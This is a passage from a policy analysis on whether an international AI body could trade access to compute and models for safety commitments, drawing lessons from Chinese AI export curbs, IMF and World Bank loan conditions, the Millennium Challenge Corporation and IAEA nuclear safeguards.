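A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the controls would prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. ChinaTalk interprets the frontier-model rules mainly as a way to protect intellectual property, and the rules on data and cyberattacks as a way to protect state security. The thresholds support that interpretation, because a licence depends on how large or successful a model is, and the published summaries mention no dangerous-capability test that a developer could pass to get one.

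Developers have nevertheless become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI have weaker offensive cyber abilities, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. They link these changes to the October proposal. If they are right, the mere prospect of losing foreign markets led three large developers to change what they built into their models within about a month.

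Other explanations also fit the timing. Z.AI carried out security reviews before releasing GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft. In October the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, which would worry a developer even without an export rule. Alibaba may also have withheld its weights to earn more from hosted access. The draft probably strengthened a change that had already begun.

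As in the American case, a government put pressure on developers within its own jurisdiction. As reported, the draft does not ask foreign governments to test models or supervise their use. The Commerce Ministry could later add such a condition to individual licences, but it has promised automatic approval for many exports, and requiring recipients to meet a condition first would slow those exports down.

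### What rival offers do to the bargain

A government that dislikes one provider's conditions can turn to another, and the United States and China are each trying to be the one it chooses. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, chips and computing power for AI among friendly countries. Qatar and the UAE joined the following month. Membership signals that a country is a trusted partner, which may help it get chips, but the founding declaration isn't legally binding and doesn't guarantee members a fixed quantity of any of these supplies.

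The American AI Exports Program makes more concrete offers. Under an executive order of July 2025, groups of American companies can propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications for foreign buyers, and federal agencies can support them with loans and guarantees. Each package must include security measures for its models and systems, but the order doesn't require the buyer's government to adopt any frontier safety practice. The program was designed to keep buyers away from Chinese technology, and a demanding safety condition would work against that aim.

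China competes on price and openness. The Straits Times reports that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's latest models cost less than their American rivals, and Chinese developers usually let customers download their models. The October draft exempts apps and network access, so China can keep offering cheap hosted models to developing countries even if it restricts model weights.

These offers improve the outside option more for some benefits than for others. For a model that drafts letters or sorts patients' messages, the substitute is nearly as good and may be free, so a threat to withdraw the original has little force. Someone defending a power grid against hackers has fewer alternatives to a model like Mythos 5. Advanced chips are also hard to replace, since the United States controls the export of the best ones and China is itself short of computing power.

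Rivals' conditions matter as well as their prices. In the earlier example, a government received computing time worth 100 if it set up a testing office for 25, and a rival's substitute worth 60, with no conditions attached, was enough to make it refuse. If the rival also insisted on the testing office, its offer would be worth only 35, and the government would comply (0.4 × 65 = 26, just above 25). If the rival asked for nothing, the body would have to raise its benefit from 100 to more than 122.5 to get the same result. A common safety condition agreed by Washington and Beijing would therefore do more for compliance than a moderately larger offer from either.

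Such an agreement would be difficult to reach because each side gains customers by demanding less than the other. It would be easier to agree on a narrow condition that places little burden on buyers, such as requiring a ministry to report serious incidents involving the models it uses.

### What an international body would have to own

No international body controls any of the ways of cutting off access described so far. To use one, a body would need compute or models that it could withhold, a rule for withholding them, and confidence that no government would overrule it.

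A cooperation body could start with access to computing power, which the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking already provides. The European Union runs EuroHPC with its member states and several neighbouring countries, on a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. EuroHPC owns or co-owns supercomputers such as LUMI in Finland, and allocates its share of the computing time to researchers and companies through competitive calls. It can therefore refuse an applicant time from that share. But its purpose is to advance European science and industry, not to change how governments regulate AI, and its members already share a body of EU law.

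EuroHPC suggests a useful design, because its rules apply to the people who run programs on its machines. A global body could do the same and avoid bargaining with governments over their laws. It could require dangerous-capability tests for every project that trained a model above a certain size, before the weights left its facility. Its staff could run the tests on the same machines, so it wouldn't have to rely on the project's own report. It could also end a project's access within hours, without the diplomatic friction of suspending a member state.

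Owning its computing hardware wouldn't make the body independent. EuroHPC's large machines use processors designed by American companies. A global body would probably have to buy from the same companies, and it would need an American export licence to build in some countries. The host state could also cut off the data centre's electricity. The body would need a treaty with the host state to protect its premises, and long-term supply agreements approved by the exporting government.

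Access to models would be even harder to provide than access to compute. The body could buy hosted access for its members from a developer, under a contract requiring the developer to suspend a member on request. But an order like that of June 2026, which covered organisations incorporated outside the United States as well as foreign individuals, would cut off a body in Geneva along with its members. If the body installed the next large Kimi model on servers in Jakarta, the developer might need a Chinese export licence. If WAICO ran the same model in Shanghai, nothing would be exported, but the servers would be under Chinese jurisdiction. The body might reduce these risks by contracting with both an American and a Chinese developer, if neither government objected.

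A body could also rent computing time and spend the budget year by year. Renting 1,000 H100 chips for a year at $2 an hour each would cost about $17.5 million. If the chips were divided equally among WAICO's 38 members, each would have about 26 running day and night. That is a useful amount for testing models and adapting them to local languages, and the body could make each member's share depend on whether it reports AI incidents.

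The same pool of 1,000 chips would be far too small to attract a frontier developer. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations would take about eight years if each chip performed 400 trillion useful calculations a second. To finish in three months, the body would need nearly 32,000 chips, and a company able to train such a model can usually buy or rent its own. The most likely users would be universities, small companies and ministries in countries without much hardware, and many of them would need only a little computing power. Uganda's Sunbird AI, for example, could have run its evaluation on one chip in a day.

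## What conditions on development finance achieved

No AI body has attached safety conditions to its help for long enough to show whether they work, but development lenders have a much longer record. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that are running short of foreign currency, has had written guidelines on conditions since 1968, according to its *2026 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2025). The World Bank, which lends for development, began attaching conditions on a large scale in the 1980s. According to Dollar and Svensson's *What explains the success or failure of structural adjustment programs?*, aid shifted in that decade from roads and dams to policy reform because donors came to think bad policies held poor countries back more than a lack of money did.

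These lenders offer far more than any AI body does. In the year to April 2026, the IMF lent $40 billion to 18 countries, an average of over $2 billion each, according to WAM's *$40 billion in financing to 18 countries* (2026). It spent only $400 million on advice and training, which are most of what AI bodies can offer.

### How a loan programme works

A government that wants an IMF loan negotiates a list of reforms with the IMF's staff, mostly through its finance ministry and central bank. The IMF's Executive Board, which represents the member states, approves the programme. Staff check progress every three or six months, and each successful review releases another instalment. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Structural Conditionality in IMF-Supported Programs* (2007) sorts the reforms into three kinds of condition. Its examples mostly concern the sale of state companies.

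| Kind of condition | When it is due | What happens if the government misses it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior action | Before the Board approves the loan or completes a review | The payment waits | Pakistan's cabinet had to decide how to privatise the electricity company KESC |
| Performance criterion | By a fixed date during the programme | No payment unless the Board grants a waiver | Ghana had to offer a state cocoa-buying company for sale |
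| Structural benchmark | By a fixed date during the programme | IMF managers can delay the review | Mali had to invite bids to manage its airports |

Ghana missed its deadline for the cocoa company. The IMF then made the sale a prior action for the next review, and Ghana complied.

Ghana's most recent IMF programme shows how a waiver works. The IMF's Board approved $3 billion over 39 months in May 2023, after debt costs had pushed the country into its worst economic crisis in a generation. At the end of 2025 the central bank briefly exceeded a limit on its lending to the government and public bodies, a performance criterion. The Board granted a waiver in July 2026 because the breach was small and temporary and Ghana had taken corrective action, according to MyJoyOnline's *IMF Board completes 6th and final review of ECF programme*. It then released the last $371 million.

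That was a sensible decision, since stopping the money over a small accounting breach could have undone three years of recovery. But this was also the last payment. TimesLIVE's *Ghana meets debt target and gets final R6.2bn loan from IMF* (2026) reports that on the same day the IMF's deputy managing director, Bo Li, listed what Ghana still had to do, including protecting the central bank's independence and enacting conduct laws for public officials. The IMF could only recommend these steps, because it had no instalment left to withhold under the programme.

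The IMF does stop payments when a government falls too far behind. Only five of the 13 programmes that the Evaluation Office studied in depth ran to completion, though Pakistan ended one of the other eight early at its own request. The threat of suspension is therefore more serious at the IMF than at the World Bank, which almost never cancels a programme. By 2007 the Bank was moving away from such threats and increasingly preferred to reward reforms that a government had already made. Where both institutions supported the same privatisations, the IMF often set precise deadlines, while the Bank set general conditions or none.

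### How many conditions there were, and how many governments met

*IMF conditionality and development policy space, 1985–2014* (Kentikelenis, Stubbs and King, 2016) lists 55,465 conditions for 131 countries, drawn from 4,590 loan documents. The median country with an IMF programme had about 42 conditions a year between 1996 and 2007. This fell to 33–35 just after the 2008 financial crisis and rose to 44 in 2014. Mauritania had programmes in 25 of the 30 years and 1,058 conditions in total, while China borrowed only once, in 1986, and had 28 conditions.

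Most of these conditions are numerical targets, such as a ceiling on government borrowing. The rest are structural conditions, which require a particular reform, such as a new tax law or the sale of a state company. Safety practices are more like structural conditions, because they require a government to set up an office, pass a rule or change how it buys technology.

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that governments met about 85% of the IMF's macroeconomic conditions but only 54% of its structural conditions on time. The 54% figure comes from 906 conditions in 43 programmes approved between 1999 and 2003. It excludes prior actions, which governments almost always meet because the loan doesn't proceed otherwise.

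Many of the conditions required very little. The evaluators graded 1,306 of them by "structural depth", meaning how much lasting change each would bring about by itself. About 43% had little or no depth because they only required steps such as preparing a plan or submitting a draft law. Fewer than 5% had high depth, and most of those required a parliament to pass legislation. Governments met only 32% of the high-depth conditions on time.

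The strictness of a condition also made little difference to whether governments met it. They met performance criteria about as often as benchmarks, although only a missed performance criterion blocked the payment until the Board granted a waiver. This may be because governments expected to get the waiver. IMF staff may also have used performance criteria for the reforms they thought a government was most likely to avoid, which would make strict conditions look less effective than they were.

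The evaluators checked whether reform continued afterwards in each sector that the conditions covered, for instance whether a government that had published its first audit of a state company went on to restructure it. Reform continued in about 55% of the sectors, stalled in almost 40% and went backwards in the rest. The most damaging result is that these rates were almost identical whether the government had met the condition, met it late or in part, or not met it at all. Compliance was therefore a poor guide to lasting reform. This doesn't prove that the conditions had no effect, because nobody knows what these governments would have done without a programme.

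#### The 2026 review

In September 2026, the IMF finished its first review of its loan conditions since the Covid pandemic, covering 132 loan arrangements from 2018 to 2024. Governments met more than 80% of the structural conditions, on time or late, according to *Making stabilisation last* (2026), a Geo News opinion article on what the review means for Pakistan.

That figure is not directly comparable with the older 54%, which counts only conditions met on time. Governments met about half of the remaining conditions in the earlier period late or in part, which would bring the total to about 77%. The two studies differ in other ways too, so compliance may have improved only a little or not at all.

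Follow-up is still the weak point. Where a programme planned a reform as a sequence of steps, only 27% of the sequences moved to deeper reform at each step. An AI body would want this kind of progression. For example, a ministry might first publish a testing policy, then test one model, and then refuse to buy a model that fails. Because the first step is easy, a body that counted it as compliance could report high compliance for years even if members never took the later steps.

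Pakistan shows how a country can meet a target without achieving its purpose. The government reported 557,000 new income tax returns with tax to pay, above the programme's target of 500,000, but by the end of March its total tax revenue was 611 billion rupees below target. The programme was meant to collect money, but the target for returns measured registration. Counting the AI models a regulator has tested would have the same weakness if the regulator never acted on a bad result.

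### Domestic politics and the lender's effort

Better preparation and closer supervision by the lender might make conditions fail less often. Dollar and Svensson tested this idea in the version of their study published in 2000, using 220 reform programmes supported by the World Bank and the Bank's own ratings of whether each one succeeded.

They compared two sets of explanations for a programme's success. The first covered the borrower's politics, including whether the government was elected, how long it had been in power and how stable the country was. The second covered the Bank's effort, such as staff time and the number of conditions it set. At first, several measures of effort were closely related to success. But the Bank decides how much effort to make partly based on how a programme is going. If its staff give up on hopeless programmes and keep visiting promising ones, supervision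 will appear to cause success even if it does nothing.

Dollar and Svensson allowed for the possibility that effort itself depended on a programme's prospects. Effort was then no longer related to success, but political factors still were. A handful of these factors predicted the outcome correctly about three times in four. Programmes succeeded more often under elected governments and in politically stable countries, and less often under long-serving leaders.

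This finding supports choosing partners carefully over supervising them closely. It doesn't show that supervision is worthless, because nearly all the programmes in the study had some, and nobody tested what would happen if the Bank funded a programme without it.

#### The selection problem

The same difficulty affects almost every study of conditional aid. Governments choose whether to accept a programme, and those that accept may already want the reform. Suppose 50 governments want a reform, and 80% of them would carry it out with or without a loan. Another 50 don't want it, and 10% of them would carry it out either way. If only the first 50 accept a loan with conditions, 80% of the governments with conditions will reform and 10% of the others will. The conditions will seem to have raised the rate by 70 percentage points even though they had no effect.

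Selection can also make conditions look worse than they are. Countries go to the IMF because they are in trouble, and the IMF may demand the deepest reforms from the governments it trusts least. The evaluators suggested this as a reason governments reversed more than 10% of the reforms in sectors with high-depth conditions, compared with 6% overall.

An AI body would face this problem from its first year. If only governments that already planned to test AI models joined a programme that required testing, the body could report nearly perfect compliance without having changed what any member did. It would learn more about its influence from the governments that nearly refused to join.

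### Patrons and rival donors

The lender's threat also depends on whether the borrower has powerful allies. Randall Stone (2004), in *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa*, used monthly data on African countries during the 1990s to study how long the IMF kept a programme suspended after a government broke its terms. Suspensions were shorter for countries with influence over powerful states, such as those that received more American aid or belonged to the organisations that link France and Britain to their former colonies. In the earlier compliance rule, these allies lowered p.

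*Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015), by Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland, found that members of the UN Security Council received about 30% fewer IMF conditions, across as many as 314 arrangements with 101 countries between 1992 and 2008. Ten of the Council's seats go to elected members for two years at a time. A seat makes a country's vote valuable to the IMF's main shareholders but doesn't suddenly improve its economic policy. The finding therefore avoids the objection that the United States may give more aid to governments that reform, in which case the IMF would be right to forgive them sooner.

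This is stronger evidence than a simple comparison of allies and non-allies, although elections to the Council aren't random. The study also counts conditions without measuring how strict they are, and a government could have fewer conditions that were each harder to meet. In its reply to the 2007 evaluation, the IMF (2007) called such numbers "at best a crude metric". But the pattern seems to have lasted. *Toward More Effective IMF Programs*, a set of Boston University recommendations for the 2026 review, also reports that countries aligned with Western shareholders tend to get loans with less stringent conditions.

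This finding is a problem for AI cooperation because the two governments that supply advanced chips and models have many other interests. The United States has already eased its chip rules for the United Arab Emirates after the UAE supported it in a conflict. An international body would need a fixed procedure for deciding on breaches that didn't involve asking its largest donor each time, and the IMF's member states have not managed to keep politics out of the IMF's procedure.

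Rival donors also weaken conditions. In *Are "New" Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, Diego Hernandez (2017) studied African countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that the World Bank attached about 15% fewer conditions to its loans for each percentage-point increase in Chinese aid. China generally doesn't ask for the kind of economic reforms the Bank wants, so a government with Chinese money can more easily refuse them. Hernandez argues that the Bank asked for less to remain an attractive lender.

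The outside option mattered even without the borrower leaving, because the lender lowered its demands first. It is less clear how much reform was lost. Compliance with structural conditions was a poor predictor of later reform, so some of the conditions the Bank dropped may have achieved nothing anyway. An AI body should worry more about losing the few conditions that are effective, which would not necessarily survive competition between AI providers.

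### Where conditions worked better

#### EU accession

The European Union could offer a very large reward and hold back most of it until the end, advantages the IMF usually lacks. The IMF's own programmes in countries preparing to join the EU show how much these advantages mattered.

Romania's 2001 IMF programme had 46 structural conditions a year, compared with an average of 17. Romanian officials told the IMF Independent Evaluation Office that neither the number nor the level of detail was a problem. The programme reduced hidden subsidies to state companies, particularly in energy, but didn't produce permanent rules for setting prices. The conditions also served to monitor reforms that Romania needed for EU membership, so the government had two reasons to carry out many of the same reforms.

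Croatia met less than a third of its structural conditions on time and never completed its 2003 programme, which involved very little money. Yet it made good progress on labour-market reform. The IMF loan can hardly explain that progress, but the prospect of EU membership could. Both governments wanted to join, however, so selection remains a problem here too. The comparison supports the claim that a large reward makes many detailed conditions tolerable, but two countries can't establish much more than that.

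#### The Millennium Challenge Corporation

The United States tried another approach with the Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), an aid agency set up in 2004. The MCC gives large grants, usually over five years, to countries that already have relatively good policies, rather than asking governments to promise reforms. It compares each country with others of similar income on published indicators in areas such as corruption, health spending and business regulation. To qualify, a country generally has to score above the median on control of corruption and on enough of the other indicators.

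The method avoids some of the worst problems of conditional lending. The MCC doesn't need to threaten a government that has failed to qualify, because that government has never received the money. The MCC also relies on indicators that other organisations produce, which makes it harder to excuse a friendly government, although its board still makes the final choice.

Hannes Öhler, Peter Nunnenkamp and Axel Dreher (2012) examined in *Does conditionality work?* whether the prospect of money from the Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC) led governments to control corruption better. They compared changes in corruption scores between countries with more and less to gain from the MCC, grouping the countries in several ways. They found a strong improvement soon after the MCC was announced, before it had paid anyone. The effect then weakened, which they attribute to growing uncertainty about the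 timing and size of payments.

This is some of the best evidence that conditions can change policy, because the comparison deals with part of the selection problem. It also agrees with the external incentives model, in which a reward has to be believable as well as large. However, the corruption indicator measures the perceptions of experts and firms, which can improve faster than a government's conduct.

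For *Measuring the Policy Influence of the Millennium Challenge Corporation* (2013), Bradley Parks and Zachary Rice surveyed 640 policymakers and practitioners in 100 low-income and lower-middle-income countries. Many respondents credited the MCC's eligibility rules with influencing reform in their country. Officials may exaggerate the effect of a programme they worked on, so the survey is weaker evidence than a policy change that outsiders can observe. But it does help show how the rules might have influenced reform, since an official can use a published scorecard to argue for a reform at home.

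An AI body could copy this design quite easily. It might publish four or five indicators, such as whether a government has an office that tests models and whether it publishes the results, and reserve its best computing time for members that pass. But the members with the weakest regulators would then get the least help. The body could offer training to every member and reserve only the computing time for those that pass, so a government without a testing office would still have a way to qualify.

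A median is a poor pass mark for an AI cooperation body because half the members would fail even if all of them improved, and a government couldn't know in advance how much it had to do to pass. A fixed standard would be clearer, and members could help each other meet it without reducing their own chances of passing.

### The objection that conditions override domestic choice

Even a condition that works may be illegitimate. Critics of the IMF have long argued that a government should answer to its own voters, not a lender's staff, for how it taxes and spends.

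Kentikelenis and colleagues object that the IMF's structural conditions reduce "policy space", a government's freedom to choose how to solve its economic problems. Until the 1980s the IMF mostly told a borrower to reduce its deficit and let it decide whether to raise taxes or cut spending. Structural conditions specified the method. The IMF promised in 2000 to set fewer of them, but Kentikelenis and colleagues found more structural benchmarks in 2014 than in any earlier year. They accuse the IMF of using new language to hide old practices.

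Officials in several borrowing countries had similar complaints. Ghanaian officials told the evaluators that IMF staff had not been flexible enough when economic shocks called for a change of plan. Kenyan officials regarded the conditions as imposed by donors. Some campaigners add that overriding a government's choice is also ineffective, because a government that never wanted a reform will comply to get the money and reverse the reform later.

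The dispute returned with the 2026 review. In *The IMF is "taking another step back towards the dark era"* (2026), Nabil Abdo of the charity Oxfam criticised the IMF for favouring "frontloaded" programmes, which make most of their spending cuts at the start, and said ordinary people would pay for them. Geo News reports that the IMF's evidence links strong early adjustment to better results later. But governments able to make large cuts early may also be the most determined or the best organised, so this evidence has the selection problem too. It also doesn't show who bears the cost, which was Abdo's concern.

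The best reply to the objection is that governments sometimes ask for conditions. A finance minister who wants to close a tax loophole can tell colleagues that the next payment depends on it, and the evaluators found economic teams using conditions this way. Ghana went further and asked the IMF for a 36-month Policy Coordination Instrument, under which the IMF reviews a country's reforms but lends it nothing. The IMF's Board considered the request in July 2026, when it cleared the last instalment of Ghana's loan. According to MyJoyOnline, the instrument was meant to show Ghana's commitment to its policies and help it attract money from donors and markets.

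Ghana accepted outside review because others would trust it more afterwards. A government could want an international review of its AI safety practices for the same reason, for instance to reassure a company deciding whether to put a data centre in the country. The reviewing body would need credibility but hardly any money.

A minister's request for a condition only partly answers complaints about it, because the minister is often trying to bind someone else. A parliament told to pass a law by June to release a loan has a fair complaint, even if the country's own finance minister suggested the date. Officials in Colombia, Ecuador, Kenya and Pakistan also warned that conditions can strengthen the opposition, particularly when they require legislation. An AI body can reduce the problem by specifying the result and leaving the method to the member. It might require independent testing of a model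 before a hospital uses it, and let each country choose whether a ministry, a university or a foreign institute does the testing.

### Features that predict success

Ownership, meaning that the officials responsible for a reform want it, is the factor the studies agree on most. Among the 13 programmes that the IMF Independent Evaluation Office examined closely, the most successful included those in Armenia, Colombia and Romania, where officials said the conditions supported an agenda largely developed at home. Kenya's programme, which the evaluators describe as "pushed from the outside", achieved little. Evaluators who know how a programme ended may be too ready to find ownership in the successes, but Dollar and Svensson reached a similar conclusion from political facts that they could measure separately.

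Compliance also depended on who had to do the work. Governments met 58% of structural conditions on time in the IMF's core areas, such as taxes and public spending, and 43% elsewhere. The finance ministries and central banks that negotiated the programmes usually controlled the core areas. Elsewhere, they had to persuade another ministry that had made no commitment. Compliance also fell as programmes covered more sectors, but not as the number of conditions rose. A finance ministry could keep track of 20 tax measures more easily than five measures spread across five ministries.

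Good programmes also had a plan. In Armenia and Colombia, each condition addressed a specific problem and led to the next step over several years. Many of the loans to poorer countries were planned no more than a year ahead, and often came with no explanation of why the government had to meet these particular conditions.

For an AI body, the most promising condition is therefore one that the ministry receiving the benefit can meet on its own. A health ministry that gets computing time could agree to test every AI system it buys, such as one that sorts patients' messages, and to publish the results before it applies for the next year's allocation. The least promising condition is that the country pass a law requiring private developers to test their models. This would need the cooperation of parliament, at least one other ministry and companies that receive nothing. It is a high-depth condition,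 the kind that governments met on time in less than a third of cases. However, such a law is much closer to what frontier safety requires than a ministry's tests of the systems it buys.

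## Conditions on nuclear and electronics exports

Countries that export nuclear technology require the buyer to promise not to make weapons with it and to let inspectors check. These conditions are closer to AI safety than those of development lenders, who ask a government to change how it runs its economy. Most proposals to trade access to AI for safer practices borrow from the nuclear bargain, which dates from the 1950s.

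### Civilian help in return for inspections

Under its Statute, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and tries to ensure that nobody uses its help for military purposes. To prevent military use, it relies on safeguards. *Controlling the "Absolute Weapon"* (Brown, 2012) describes these as measures to verify that countries don't misuse civil nuclear facilities or divert material from them.

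The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 extended the bargain to almost every country. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to share technology.

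States and companies supply most of the reactors and fuel. The IAEA's Technical Cooperation Programme provides expert advice, fellowships, training courses and equipment, according to Boureston and Lacey in *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*. The agency also owns one reserve of reactor fuel, in Kazakhstan, which is enough to load a single large reactor. A member whose normal supply breaks down can buy from this reserve if it has safeguards on all its nuclear material and a clean record with inspectors.

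A government that wants technical help first signs an agreement to use it peacefully. The agency's staff, including its safeguards department, then review the request, and the 35-nation Board of Governors decides. Four subjects get special attention because they lead most directly to a bomb: enriching uranium, reprocessing spent fuel to extract plutonium, producing heavy water and handling plutonium. Enrichment is the best-known problem. The same machines can produce fuel for a power station or, if they run longer, uranium for a weapon.

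Boureston and Lacey point out that the programme treats NPT members and non-members alike, so a government can get the agency's help without joining the treaty. They propose making compliance with the treaty a condition of help. The Statute already lets the Board suspend assistance to a country that breaks its safeguards obligations, ask for materials and equipment back, and suspend the country's privileges as a member. WAICO's agreement doesn't appear to contain any comparable power.

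### How inspectors account for nuclear material

Safeguards are largely a form of bookkeeping. For each facility and period, inspectors work out

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Suppose a store opens the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg, ships 80 kg and closes with 511 kg. Nine kilograms are missing, which would be a serious discrepancy because the IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a first bomb. Inspectors check the operator's figures by taking their own samples. They also seal containers and install cameras to show whether anyone has moved the material between visits.

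The method works less well at large plants. A reprocessing plant might handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, so a 1% measurement error would be 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Bookkeeping also covers only sites that inspectors know about. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret weapons programme, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

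Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, argues that the safeguards system could not react quickly enough to a diversion of material, even with better tools. Of the violations he reviews, the IAEA itself detected only North Korea's. He also blames the agency's conflicting goals of promoting nuclear power and policing it. An AI body that provided computing time and carried out inspections would have the same conflict, because its development staff would want projects to go ahead and its inspectors would sometimes have to stop them.

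### What the IAEA withheld from Iran

The clearest case of the IAEA cutting off help began in November 2006, when the Board declined to assist Iran with a heavy-water reactor at Arak. According to Boureston and Lacey, the reactor could have produced about 9 kg of weapons-grade plutonium a year, enough for one or two bombs. In December the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran through Resolution 1737. The resolution limited IAEA technical cooperation with Iran to food, agriculture, medicine, safety and other humanitarian purposes, with an exception for light-water reactors, which are harder to use for weapons.

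The agency's staff then reviewed all 55 projects in which Iran did or could take part. The IAEA's *Cooperation between the Islamic Republic of Iran and the Agency* (2007) gives their recommendations, which the Board approved in March 2007.

| Decision | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 33 | Cancer treatment, foot-and-mouth disease tests, training for Iran's nuclear regulator, safe start-up of the Bushehr power plant |
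| Screen each activity | 12 | General training in nuclear science, repair of nuclear instruments |
| Stop | 10 | Planning for future power plants, a nuclear technology centre, use of radiation to make cable insulation |

UN News' *In nuclear dispute with Iran UN atomic watchdog suspends 22 technical aid projects* (2007) counts the second and third groups together, but DW's *IAEA Cuts Aid to Iran* (2007) shows that only ten projects stopped completely.

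Some of the ten projects posed no obvious danger. The one on cable insulation, for example, fell outside the permitted purposes because it was industrial. The cuts therefore went somewhat beyond denying Iran dangerous knowledge.

The cuts had no visible effect on Iran's policy. Days before the Board's decision, ElBaradei (2007) reported in *Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board of Governors* that Iran had not suspended its enrichment or heavy-water work as the Security Council required. Iran said the cuts would not affect enrichment, and it was right. It had about 19,000 centrifuges by the time of its 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers. It gave up the original design of its Arak reactor only in that deal, in return for relief from sanctions on its oil exports and banks.

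Under the compliance rule used earlier, no realistic value of p could have made compliance worthwhile for Iran. The benefit at stake was ten modest projects and parts of twelve others, while complying would have meant suspending a programme that the government saw as a matter of national pride and security. Iran also didn't need the IAEA's help to enrich uranium, because it had got its centrifuge designs from the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan.

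The agency's way of sorting projects is still useful. An AI body that suspended a member could keep supporting its crop-disease models and training its regulators, and stop only the help that might contribute to cyberattacks. Cutting off safety training would make little sense, because the member's accidents could also hurt other countries. But sorting would be harder for AI. The agency's staff could judge a cancer project quickly, but they had to screen general training in nuclear science activity by activity. Most of what AI bodies offer is similarly general, such as courses on adapting language models, which could help either hospitals or hackers.

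During the Board's deliberations on the cuts, developing countries including Cuba, Indonesia, Sudan, Syria and Venezuela complained that others were using technical cooperation as a political tool. The Security Council resolution gave the Board a legal answer. An AI body probably could not count on the same support, because the United States and China can each veto a resolution aimed at themselves or a close partner.

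### Whether nuclear help spreads weapons

Some researchers think the bargain is counterproductive because civilian help makes weapons more likely. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested this using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Fuhrmann found this even for help that looks harmless, such as training nuclear scientists or supplying a research reactor.

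India is the standard example. It promised to use a research reactor from Canada only for peaceful purposes, then used it to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974.

In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied nuclear assistance from the IAEA itself, the most widely available kind, which earlier research had left out. They found that countries receiving assistance related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of steps from uranium mining to spent fuel, were more likely to seek weapons. This result is a bigger problem for international bodies than Fuhrmann's, because the IAEA reviews its projects for this danger.

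Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) contest Fuhrmann's inference in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Causation could run the other way, since a government that already wants a bomb has a strong reason to sign civilian agreements and send its scientists abroad. Agreements are also an imperfect measure of help, because some lead to a working reactor and others to very little.

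The kind of help seems to matter a great deal. Kroenig, in *Importing the Bomb*, used separate data on sensitive transfers, such as help with an enrichment plant, and found that they were an important factor in which countries acquired weapons. If sensitive transfers cause most of the danger, a supplier can avoid most of it by withholding a few technologies and sharing the rest, but that would not be enough if Fuhrmann is right about training.

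In *Supply to Deny*, Gibbons (2019) uses case studies of governments' decisions to argue that offers of nuclear technology persuaded states to join the NPT and related agreements. Indonesia, Japan and Egypt joined partly to get technology from Western suppliers. NPT membership makes a later weapons programme harder because the state has to deceive inspectors or leave the treaty openly.

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that few civilian programmes have turned into weapons programmes largely because outside governments worked to prevent it. Hymans (2011) goes further, using the case of Yugoslavia to argue that civil nuclear cooperation can make it harder for a developing country to build a bomb. This could happen if the country's best scientists go abroad to study and stay there.

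These findings conflict less than they appear to, because Fuhrmann and Gibbons measure different effects. Suppose suppliers offer nuclear help to 100 countries. The help might make bombs easier to build and lead two more countries to try. The same offer might bring 20 countries into the NPT, three of which would otherwise have started a weapons programme. Fuhrmann's evidence covers the first effect and Gibbons's the second, but neither gives a reliable net figure. Joining the NPT also doesn't guarantee compliance, since Iraq, Libya and North Korea all pursued weapons after joining.

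About 30 countries operate nuclear power stations but only nine have nuclear weapons, so civilian nuclear technology does not usually lead to a bomb. Help with enrichment and reprocessing is probably dangerous, while the danger of other help seems to depend on inspections and on how much the recipient wants a weapon.

### Why suppliers had to act together

A single supplier can achieve little by attaching conditions to its exports, as the United States found in India. It had built a nuclear power station at Tarapur, near Mumbai, and supplied the fuel. In 1978, after India's 1974 nuclear test, Congress barred nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states without safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. India refused these safeguards, and the United States stopped supplying fuel. France agreed to supply it instead in 1982, so India kept the station fuelled without opening its uninspected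 facilities to inspectors.

The main exporters had formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response to the same test. At first its guidelines required safeguards only on the exports themselves, so a country could run an imported reactor under inspection and an uninspected home-built one next door. In 1992 the group agreed that members would sell reactors or fuel to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if all its nuclear activities were under safeguards. A buyer could no longer avoid this condition by going to France instead of the United States.

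Article III of the NPT allows exports as long as the exported material is under safeguards. The stricter condition, which the AI proposals below sometimes credit to the treaty, came 24 years later from a group of supplier countries without legal powers. An AI agreement might similarly start with conditions on the exported chips and later extend them to a country's whole AI industry.

In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for India, which had never joined the NPT. The United States had pressed for the exception because it wanted closer relations with New Delhi. In return, India separated its civilian and military facilities, repeated its promise not to test weapons and agreed to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards. India kept its weapons, and the other eight reactors remained outside inspection.

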